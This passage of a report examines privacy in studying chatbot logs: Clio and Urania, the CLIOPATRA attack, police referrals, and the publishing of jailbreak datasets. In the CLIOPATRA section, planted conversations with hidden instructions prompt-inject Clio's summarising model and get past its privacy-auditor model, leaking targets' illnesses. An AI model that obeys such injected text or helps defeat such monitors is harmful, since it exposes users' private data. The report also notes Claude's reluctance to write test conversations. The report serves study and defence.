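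This works only if enough people have used the prompt. A jailbreak that appears in the log from one address, and a week later on a forum under a username, may be traceable to its author. If the log also has a stable code for each address, a reader could then link that username to everything else the author asked the chatbot. Rare and new jailbreaks, which are often the most interesting to researchers, therefore need more protection than famous ones.

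## Studying conversations without reading them

Removing names from conversations still leaves many clues to who wrote them, so some researchers study only descriptions of groups of conversations. An analyst might learn, for example, that 300 people asked how to treat diseased roses without seeing what any of them typed. The best-documented tool for this is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It is good at finding common topics, but to protect privacy it relies largely on language models following instructions to leave out personal details. Outside researchers have tricked a copy of it into revealing those details.

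### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin and colleagues describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details.
2. Another program converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard method called k-means then groups the answers whose numbers are most alike into clusters.
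3. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger language model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with similar answers from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
5. A language model acting as a privacy auditor grades each summary from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2.

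Suppose someone tells Claude that honey fungus has killed their neighbour Sam's plum tree in Ludlow. Clio might record that the user asked how to stop a tree disease from spreading, and the analyst would see only a cluster called something like "Diagnose and treat plant diseases". Clio also groups the clusters under broader topics, so the analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands of narrower ones.

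Some questions have a fixed set of answers, such as which language the user wrote in. Clio simply counts these, without clustering them.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the model that reads each one. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours.

### How accurate and how private it is

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted best. It placed 94% of them correctly, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language.

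Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations, which made the test data worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. The 84% is the more relevant figure for a study of misuse, but even this test covered only what users wanted, so it didn't measure whether Clio could distinguish a jailbreak from a plain harmful request for the same thing.

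Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This bias toward harmful requests helps investigators find misuse, but it could make a conversation mostly about homework look like an attack.

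The researchers checked 5,000 real conversations at three stages for details that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations contained such details, compared with about 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the cluster summaries, which are all that an analyst normally sees.

A language model did this checking too. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless summaries. The test is therefore evidence that the model recognises obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it recognises identifying combinations of ordinary facts. Nobody in the 5,000 conversations was trying to make Clio leak private information, so the audit covers only accidental leaks, not attacks.

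Tamkin and colleagues rely on several layers of protection to keep Clio from revealing private details, and acknowledge that the layers could fail together. They don't claim a formal guarantee of privacy, because Clio publishes free text. To prove that Clio could never reveal a secret, they would have to show that its models leave private details out of what they write about every possible conversation, including ones designed to confuse them, and nobody knows how to prove that about a language model.

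### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, apply it to single conversations. For a procedure *M* that involves some randomness, and any two logs *x* and *x*′ that differ by one conversation, the guarantee is:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

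Here *E* is any set of possible results, such as all reports that mention a certain illness. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one conversation can make such a result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, one conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and 148 times when ε is 5. A smaller ε therefore means more privacy.

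Counts are the easiest results to protect. Suppose a company publishes the exact number of employees' conversations that contained a jailbreak, and a manager already knows about all but one of the conversations. The manager could use the count to work out whether the last one contained a jailbreak. The company can prevent this by adding a random whole number to the count, chosen so that larger errors are less likely. At ε = 1, the published count would be within three of the true one about 97% of the time. An error of three hardly matters for a count of 500, but it makes a count of two useless.

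The guarantee holds no matter what the manager knows, and it doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. But each publication that draws on the same conversation adds to the total ε, so the protection weakens as a company releases new counts.

### Urania and the detail it loses

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to give this guarantee for written summaries. Like Clio, it first has a model describe each conversation and converts the description into numbers. It then adds noise to the clustering, so that no single conversation has much effect on a cluster's centre. It also adds noise to each cluster's size before dropping the small clusters.

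Urania differs mainly in how it writes its summaries. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the summary from these keywords alone. Someone who tricked the first model could therefore change at most five keyword choices, all from a list that contains no private details.

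The researchers ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of a simplified Clio's topics it also found. The total ε in this table is the sum of the values they used for each step.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics found | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% | About 3,700 |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% | About 3,300 |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% | Not reported |
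| High | 5 | 7.8% | About 300 |

At its strictest setting, Urania misses more than nine in ten topics, yet it still allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. That figure is a worst-case limit, and the actual leakage may be far smaller.

The summaries that remain are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on its list. A language model used as a judge still rated Urania's summaries better in 62 to 70% of comparisons, though its average score for each system's summaries was below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model rated Urania's summaries better merely because they were broader, and that people would notice the missing detail.

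The fixed list seriously limits a study of attacks. Researchers could add words such as "role-play" and "encoding", but they would still find only the techniques they had thought of. A new kind of jailbreak would fall under a vague heading, or be left out of the results because too few people had tried it.

Urania also protects each conversation rather than each user. If ε is 1 for one conversation, it can reach 18 for a person with 18 similar ones, and the limit rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 66 million. Narotica's users averaged about 18 uses per IP address in WildChat, so the guarantee would be weakest for the persistent jailbreakers who might most fear exposure. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work.

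### Planting secrets to see what leaks

Researchers can test a system that has no formal privacy guarantee by planting secrets in its data and looking for them in its output. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 one-turn conversations, many containing an invented email address, phone number or other unique string. A simple program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it.

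Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared, about one for each leaking cluster. Some leakage is expected when summaries quote users.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and masked anything in the summaries that looked like an identifier. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32. This is weak evidence that masking works on real secrets, because the filter included patterns designed to match the planted strings. Mehta also didn't test the two defences separately, so it's unclear how much the minimum cluster size contributed.

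CanaryBench is a useful warning against quoting users in a report on attacks, but it doesn't test Clio, whose models paraphrase conversations.

### How CLIOPATRA got past Clio's layers

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) put Clio's design to a much harder test by attacking it. For their paper *CLIOPATRA*, posted in March 2026 and later accepted by NeurIPS, they built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus an artificial medical conversation from one target. They repeated this for 100 targets, all imaginary, so no real patient's data was at risk.

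The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to find out which of 47 illnesses the target had mentioned. A language model given only these clues guessed correctly 22% of the time. The attacker added fake conversations that resembled the target's and contained hidden instructions for Clio's models. If Clio grouped the target's conversation with the fakes, those instructions could lead it to include the target's illness in the cluster's summary.

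The researchers tried this with four families of models running the copy. In one version of the attack, the attacker always answered, guessing when the summaries didn't help. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a summary named an illness.

| Models running Clio | Correct, with guesses allowed | Targets answered by the cautious attacker | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
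| Qwen 3 | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3 | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" matches the cautious attack on Qwen. With the Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the cautious attacker learned the illness of 17% of targets. That is less than the 22% the guesser got right, but unlike the guesser, the cautious attacker could tell which answers were correct, which makes the information far more useful for purposes such as blackmail.

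The attack also worked outside medical conversations. In a smaller test on requests for computer code, it recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial conversations. Those conversations told the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to extract. But real users do paste such keys into chatbots, as Mireshghallah and colleagues found in WildChat.

### Why several layers weren't enough

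If three checks each missed one leak in ten and their failures were unrelated, only one leak in 1,000 would get past all three. This is why layered checks work well against accidental leaks. But an attacker can design a single text to defeat every check, which makes the failures related.

Each of Clio's protections also had a weakness. The model that describes conversations often included the illness even without an attack. With Claude, 49% of the descriptions of the target conversations contained it. The instructions mention names and phone numbers, and a model could easily treat a common illness as information that doesn't identify anyone.

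The minimum cluster size is supposed to keep any one person from being singled out, but here the attacker had created all the other accounts in the target's cluster. Clio counts accounts, and it can't distinguish 50 real users from one real user and 49 fake accounts. The model that writes the summaries was open to prompt injection because, like a chatbot, it has no separate channel for instructions.

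The privacy auditor did no better. It flagged none of the 163 summaries, across the four families of models, from which Annamalai and colleagues had correctly extracted an illness. It gave more than half of them the top grade, and its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that the symptoms were common. The attacker already knew who the target was and needed only the illness. An auditor that sees only the summary can't account for that knowledge, though its grades would be reasonable for a reader who knew nothing about the target.

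Differential privacy gave better protection. The researchers tested a version of Urania whose keyword list contained all the possible illnesses, which favours the attacker. At ε = 25, only 15 to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, because the noise sometimes put the wrong illness in the summary. At ε = 50, all the confident answers were correct again when Qwen ran the system. Both values of ε are far too high to guarantee anything useful, so the noise protected people more than was mathematically guaranteed.

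Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both *CLIOPATRA* and *URANIA*, so one of the people who tested Clio had helped build a competing system, Urania. This is a reason for other groups to repeat the work, though the paper also acknowledges that Urania loses a lot of detail.

### Would the attack work on Anthropic?

The attack became much weaker as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude, the cautious version gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure comes from two targets in 100, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

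Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) considers whether an outsider could expose someone by planting conversations, and calls this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the period it sampled only after a study is over, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be chosen at random from a huge volume of traffic, land in the same cluster as the target, and get past both the software and the staff who review every summary.

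*CLIOPATRA* answers some of these points. An attacker can plant more fakes to make up for random sampling, and can vary their wording so that a search for duplicates misses them. The researchers also made a stealthier version, in which the summary looks like an ordinary request and the illness appears as an innocent topic. With Claude, it worked almost as often as the obvious version. They measured whether these summaries still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, but this doesn't show whether a human reviewer would notice something odd. They also point out that an employee who can see the summaries could work with an outsider who plants the conversations.

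The attacker's biggest problem is that the target's own conversation has to be in the sample, and planting more fakes doesn't make that more likely. In the experiments, the target's conversation was always in the sample. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000 and the attack worked on 2% of the targets sampled, the chance of exposing a particular conversation would be about one in 50,000. So Anthropic is probably right that an outsider has little hope of exposing a chosen person through an occasional study.

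The risk is greater for small or filtered collections, which studies of attacks on chatbots often need. If 1% of 250,000 conversations are hostile and researchers cluster only those, they have 2,500 conversations, and the attack worked fairly often on collections of that size. A small company that ran a copy of Clio on all its customers' chats would also lose the protection of random sampling.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a leak. Clio's instructions focus on identifiers, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that its designers promised much broader privacy. Anthropic's 2026 appendix largely settles this in favour of Annamalai and colleagues, since its list of harms includes learning that an identifiable person has a serious medical condition, even if the published data never states it directly.

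### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 26, 2026) announced the results of a pilot with three outside groups. A Stanford lab studied how people work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how users feel, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. METR's results came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and only from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

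The researchers wrote the questions that Claude would answer about each conversation. They first tested the questions on WildChat, where they could read the text and check whether the answers made sense. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff then approved the questions, and the company ran the analysis on its own computers. The researchers received only the cluster summaries and counts.

The trial runs didn't catch every mistake, because people use WildChat more casually than they use Claude. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that Claude had misinterpreted the wording. A question about jailbreaks could fail the same way, since most jailbreaks in WildChat are attempts to get erotica.

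Under the contracts, the groups could publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups had described its method, but says the conclusions are theirs alone. It also published the data the groups received, so other researchers can check the groups' interpretation, but not the conversations behind the data.

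Before the release, Anthropic asked a laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the cluster summaries. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit. It identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source program, because the summary had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach of privacy, since many unrelated people use the program, but it still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

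The audit is good evidence that an outsider couldn't easily identify people from this release. It doesn't rule out the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because the team worked only from the finished summaries and couldn't plant conversations beforehand.

Readers can also work out some hidden numbers in the release by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, if a cluster has 100 conversations and the report lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it reveals something about an identifiable person. Adding noise to the counts would prevent this kind of inference.

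Despite the contracts, Anthropic decides much more than which results to share. It chose groups it already knew, set the sampling period and paid for the runs. It withheld or edited clusters that described how users had bypassed its safeguards, but shared most clusters that described what those users were trying to do.

Altered or missing clusters accounted for 4.28% of the conversations in Stanford's data, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. These figures cover clusters that Anthropic changed for any reason, so they are not jailbreak rates. An affected cluster may also contain innocent conversations, and jailbreaks may be scattered through clusters that Anthropic left unchanged.

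### What summaries can show about attacks

Clio is best at finding attacks that many accounts repeat. Besides the spam network, Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster in which many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated and banned the accounts for acting together. Because it groups conversations by meaning, Clio can also catch copies reworded to avoid a search for identical text. It would probably have found WildChat's most popular jailbreaks easily.

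Clio is much worse at finding rare attacks. *CLIOPATRA* assumes a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, so in a sample of 250,000, a technique would have to appear in at least one in 5,000 conversations to form its own cluster. A minimum of 500 would raise this to one in 500. Raising the minimum to protect users, as Anthropic plans to, also hides more kinds of attack. One person who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot will never appear as a cluster, however serious the case, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't show that something didn't happen. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because attackers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

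Researchers can count rarer events by having a model answer fixed questions about the conversations. Anthropic's election analysis found a handful of breaches, far too few to form a cluster under *CLIOPATRA*'s assumption about cluster size. But an outsider who can't read the conversations has no way to check whether the model labelled those breaches correctly.

The size of a cluster is also a poor measure of how common an attack is. Anthropic tells researchers not to use clusters this way, for several reasons:

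- Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics. A jailbreak in the middle of a long coding session might be counted only as coding.
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters.
- The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour, so a title can sound worse than most of the conversations under it.
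- If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong even in the harmless ones.

Anthropic recommends measuring how often something happens by asking questions with a fixed set of answers, including one for "nothing notable". It also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations, not to judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt. The 94% figure is therefore not evidence that Clio can detect when a jailbreak has succeeded.

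Logs of attacks pose a further problem because they contain many prompts written to take control of language models. A jailbreak aimed at the chatbot might also affect the model that Clio uses to describe the conversation. For example, a prompt that orders the chatbot to treat everything as fiction might lead Clio to record an attempt to get malware as a request for a story. *CLIOPATRA* shows that instructions written to manipulate Clio can work, but it is unknown how often ordinary jailbreaks affect it by accident. Researchers could find out by running Clio on a public log such as WildChat and comparing its descriptions of known jailbreaks with labels from people who have read them.

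## Publishing the findings and acting on them

Researchers can often study how people use chatbots from summaries, without finding out who wrote what, but a provider that wants to stop an attacker has to know which account to ban. Providers therefore apply weaker privacy rules when they look for misuse, and their staff sometimes read the chats or report them to the police.

### The safety exception

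Anthropic's Clio normally drops small clusters of conversations and removes summaries that might identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues explain that it skips both steps when Anthropic is looking for misuse, and that a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated staff can read the flagged conversations in a secure environment.

Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review to train its safeguards, even if the user hasn't allowed training. It makes a similar exception for business customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic normally doesn't store these customers' messages, but it can keep the results of its safety classifiers, and the agreements don't fully cover misuse.

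The main argument for these exceptions is that ordinary privacy rules would hide the worst attackers. A minimum cluster size that protects someone asking about a rare illness also protects someone building malware alone. Staff can see networks of accounts only if they can compare the accounts. And if users could keep flagged chats out of safety training, attackers could withhold the examples most useful for stopping them.

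The exception also applies to people who threaten nobody. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Staff found many harmless uses, such as explaining the political system, and some clusters that needed a closer look. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is legal but broke the company's rules. A company can enforce its own terms, but the danger from malware is a poor reason to search political conversations for people writing campaign material.

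False accusations are the most obvious risk, since classifiers also flag innocent chats about résumés and computer security. A cluster can also include innocent people, because its title may not fit every conversation in it. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic therefore doesn't ban accounts automatically based on clusters alone.

Monitoring can also discourage lawful use. A computer security student might stop asking how malware works, and a novelist might avoid questions about poisons. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reports that OpenAI's disclosure of human review unsettled users who had thought their chats were private. That reaction doesn't show how many people changed what they typed.

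Users also have little way of knowing whether someone has read their chats. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people can appeal its enforcement decisions. This helps a user who has lost an account, but OpenAI doesn't say that it tells users when a reviewer has read a chat and found nothing wrong. Telling users immediately could warn a real attacker, but telling them a few months later would usually avoid that problem. Companies could at least publish how many chats their staff read and how many of those were harmless.

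The exception is easiest to defend when the suspected harm is serious, software has already flagged the chat for a specific reason, and few people can read it. It is harder to defend if the company also trains on the chat. If a reviewer decides the flag was a false alarm, there is no longer a reason to override the user's choice, so the ordinary rules should apply to the chat again.

### Human review and referral to the police

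OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail than its main competitors. In an August 2025 statement, covered in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, OpenAI said that a small team reviews the chats of users who seem to intend to harm others and may refer a case to the police if the danger is imminent.

In April 2026 OpenAI gave a fuller account. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, look for possible violations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged chat in context and may examine the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

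Under a policy in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

Google has human reviewers read some Gemini chats, but it doesn't appear to have published comparable criteria for reporting a user to the police. Anthropic does make such reports, and Brinsa, a consultant, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the company made two within six weeks without having published a threshold for either.

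*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If ChatGPT's traffic was still at its July 2025 level of 2.6 billion messages a day, 200 referrals in a quarter would be about one for every 1.2 billion messages. Referrals are therefore very rare, but the rate is a poor measure of how often users make threats, because it depends on what the software detects and how serious a threat must be for reviewers to refer it. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, though it hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

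OpenAI cited a case in Brazil, among others, as evidence that referrals work. The police arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August 2026 with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

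The arrested man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of such evidence and stress that the whole conversation needs to be analysed. If the lawyer is right, investigators couldn't tell from what they received whether ChatGPT had treated the messages as a story, tried to calm the man down or encouraged him. Fiction is also one of the most common disguises for a jailbreak, so a violent message can be a threat, a scene in a story or an attempt to trick the chatbot. A company that reports a user should send the chatbot's replies too.

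Other cases have ended very differently:

- The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida man who had typed a detailed plan that included places the woman often went. After OpenAI reported him, a court sentenced him to eight years' probation.
- Deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, as Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) adds that Anthropic's human review team had flagged the chat and that she faced a felony charge.
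- Police in South Korea visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat with Claude. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that Anthropic had given his messages and personal data to the FBI, and that the police found no dangerous materials.

The first case is good evidence that a referral can protect someone. The South Korean search doesn't prove that the report was a mistake, since a person can make a serious threat without owning a weapon. But Anthropic was both the target of the threat and the judge of whether to report it, which is a reason to publish a threshold for reporting. Appeals are also a much weaker safeguard for referrals than for bans, because a successful appeal can restore an account but can't undo an arrest.

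University researchers can seldom intervene in time, because they usually receive logs without names and months after the conversations took place. If they find a credible recent threat, they need the provider to identify the account. Before reading the logs, a research team should decide who will contact the provider and in what circumstances, and should mention this in any consent notice.

### Keeping the records in the customer's cloud

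Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company keep their data. Many of Anthropic's business customers therefore had zero-retention agreements. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required these customers to let it store their data if they wanted to use its most capable new models (Anthropic, 2026). The change didn't affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept consumers' chats.

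Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company wanted to keep the data for 30 days. An attacker can divide the work among many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them. Such a system can also miss a stolen login, because each of the thief's requests may look like an employee's. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives the example of an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

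Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the new rule hard to accept. On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 of them. A customer that turns on all of its options gets the following arrangement:

1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
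2. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen logins.
3. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security staff collect the case and investigate.

EFS entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. OpenAI is developing a rival system, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that system would send OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text that triggered it, whereas Anthropic's flags go to the customer.

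EFS reduces the number of organisations that hold the data, but a thief could still steal them from the customer's cloud account, and a court could still order the customer to hand them over. The customer also has to pay for the storage and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, staff the alert queue. A small firm without the staff that a large bank already has for this may leave the alerts unread.

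The design suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's login. It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, because the warning then goes to the attacker. Anthropic can reduce this risk by carefully vetting the organisations it accepts. Anthropic also gives up examples that could improve its classifiers, although it allows itself to train safeguards on consumers' flagged chats.

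Consumers get none of this extra control. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the most capable models. A person who tells Claude about an illness can't restrict who reads the chat the way a bank can by insisting that only its own staff read its employees' chats. Individual users have less bargaining power. They also have no security team to receive the alerts, so EFS couldn't simply be extended to them.

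### Sharing attacks with other researchers

Researchers who collect attacks must decide whether to publish the text. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M so that others could study them. Lin and colleagues planned to require people to fill out a form to request ToxicChat. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to the companies whose models they had tested.

Defenders need real examples. The small model that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat caught far more of the dataset's jailbreaks than OpenAI's tool did at the time. Removing hostile chats before release, as WildChat's publishers did for a later version, also makes it harder for outsiders to study how jailbreaks change.

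Publication can help attackers too. Creo and colleagues warn that ordinary users might adopt sophisticated attacks from the research literature. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks written by others, which gives this worry some support. But those users took their prompts from forums, and there is little evidence of how many people search academic datasets for attacks to copy.

The harm a release does depends largely on what is already public. People have been sharing the "Do Anything Now" prompt on Reddit for years, so printing it in a dataset gives attackers almost nothing new. Releasing a new method that works on current models can do more harm, particularly if its inventors have kept it within a small group. Researchers can tell the provider about such a method first and hold back the text until the provider has had time to respond.

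Waiting to publish doesn't remove all of the risk. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, about 29% of Shen and colleagues' prompts still worked at least a tenth of the time. OpenAI can update ChatGPT for everyone at once, but nobody can recall copies of a downloadable model that people already have, so an attack on such a model may keep working for years.

Publishing the chatbot's reply often calls for more caution than publishing the user's prompt. If a jailbreak got the chatbot to give instructions for a poison, anyone who reads the log can use them without knowing how to jailbreak anything. Withholding the replies may also hinder defenders little, since Lin and colleagues found that adding them to the users' messages didn't significantly improve their jailbreak detector. Researchers studying whether attacks succeed do need the replies, but they could request them separately.

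Some material is illegal to possess, whatever its research value. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* notes that possessing or creating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, so companies can't use it to test their models. A team whose log includes uploaded images needs legal advice about this before it opens them.

Requiring a request form and a maintainer's approval for access to the data is a reasonable compromise for new attacks that still work. It deters casual copying and leaves a record of who has the data. But it also favours researchers at well-known institutions, and one careless recipient can leak the data. For old, widely copied prompts, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and open publication is better.

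### The people who read the messages

Someone has to read at least part of a log to check what the software found. The messages may describe rape, torture or suicide, and annotators have to read them closely enough to choose a label. Tamkin and colleagues list repetitive work and the risk of distress among the ethical problems with human review, and Clio is partly an attempt to avoid such review.

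The evidence of harm comes mainly from commercial labelling and content moderation. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. All four workers it interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Four interviews can't show how common such harm is, and these workers read the material for whole shifts, much more than most log studies require. But they were reading text, so the work can still be harmful without pictures.

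Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves, mainly to protect users' privacy. This also meant that the people doing the unpleasant work had chosen the project and could change how it was done. A student who depends on a supervisor for a grade or a salary may find it harder to refuse such work, even if the supervisor calls it voluntary.

Good research methods can increase annotators' exposure to abuse. Labels are more reliable when three annotators rate each message instead of one, but this means three people have to read each threat. Cercas Curry and colleagues had at least three people rate each of the 6,837 messages in ConvAbuse, which comes to more than 20,000 readings, though most of the messages weren't abusive.

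Filtering out harmless messages saves labellers time but makes the remaining work more unpleasant. In the first batch of ToxicChat, the filter removed 4,668 of 7,599 messages. If 7.1% of the batch was toxic, as in the finished dataset, about 18% of the messages left to read were toxic. The labellers saw no more toxic messages in total, but they saw them more often. A team that uses a filter should therefore shorten its labelling sessions instead of using the time saved to label more.

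Other precautions are easy to take. Annotators can see examples before they agree to take part, skip any message without giving a reason, and stop without losing pay. Software can sort messages by subject, so that someone who can't face descriptions of self-harm never has to open them. It can also label the many copies of a known jailbreak after a person has read one. Paid counselling is worth offering for longer projects, but annotators need time set aside to use it. The Kenyan workers told Time that their sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive.
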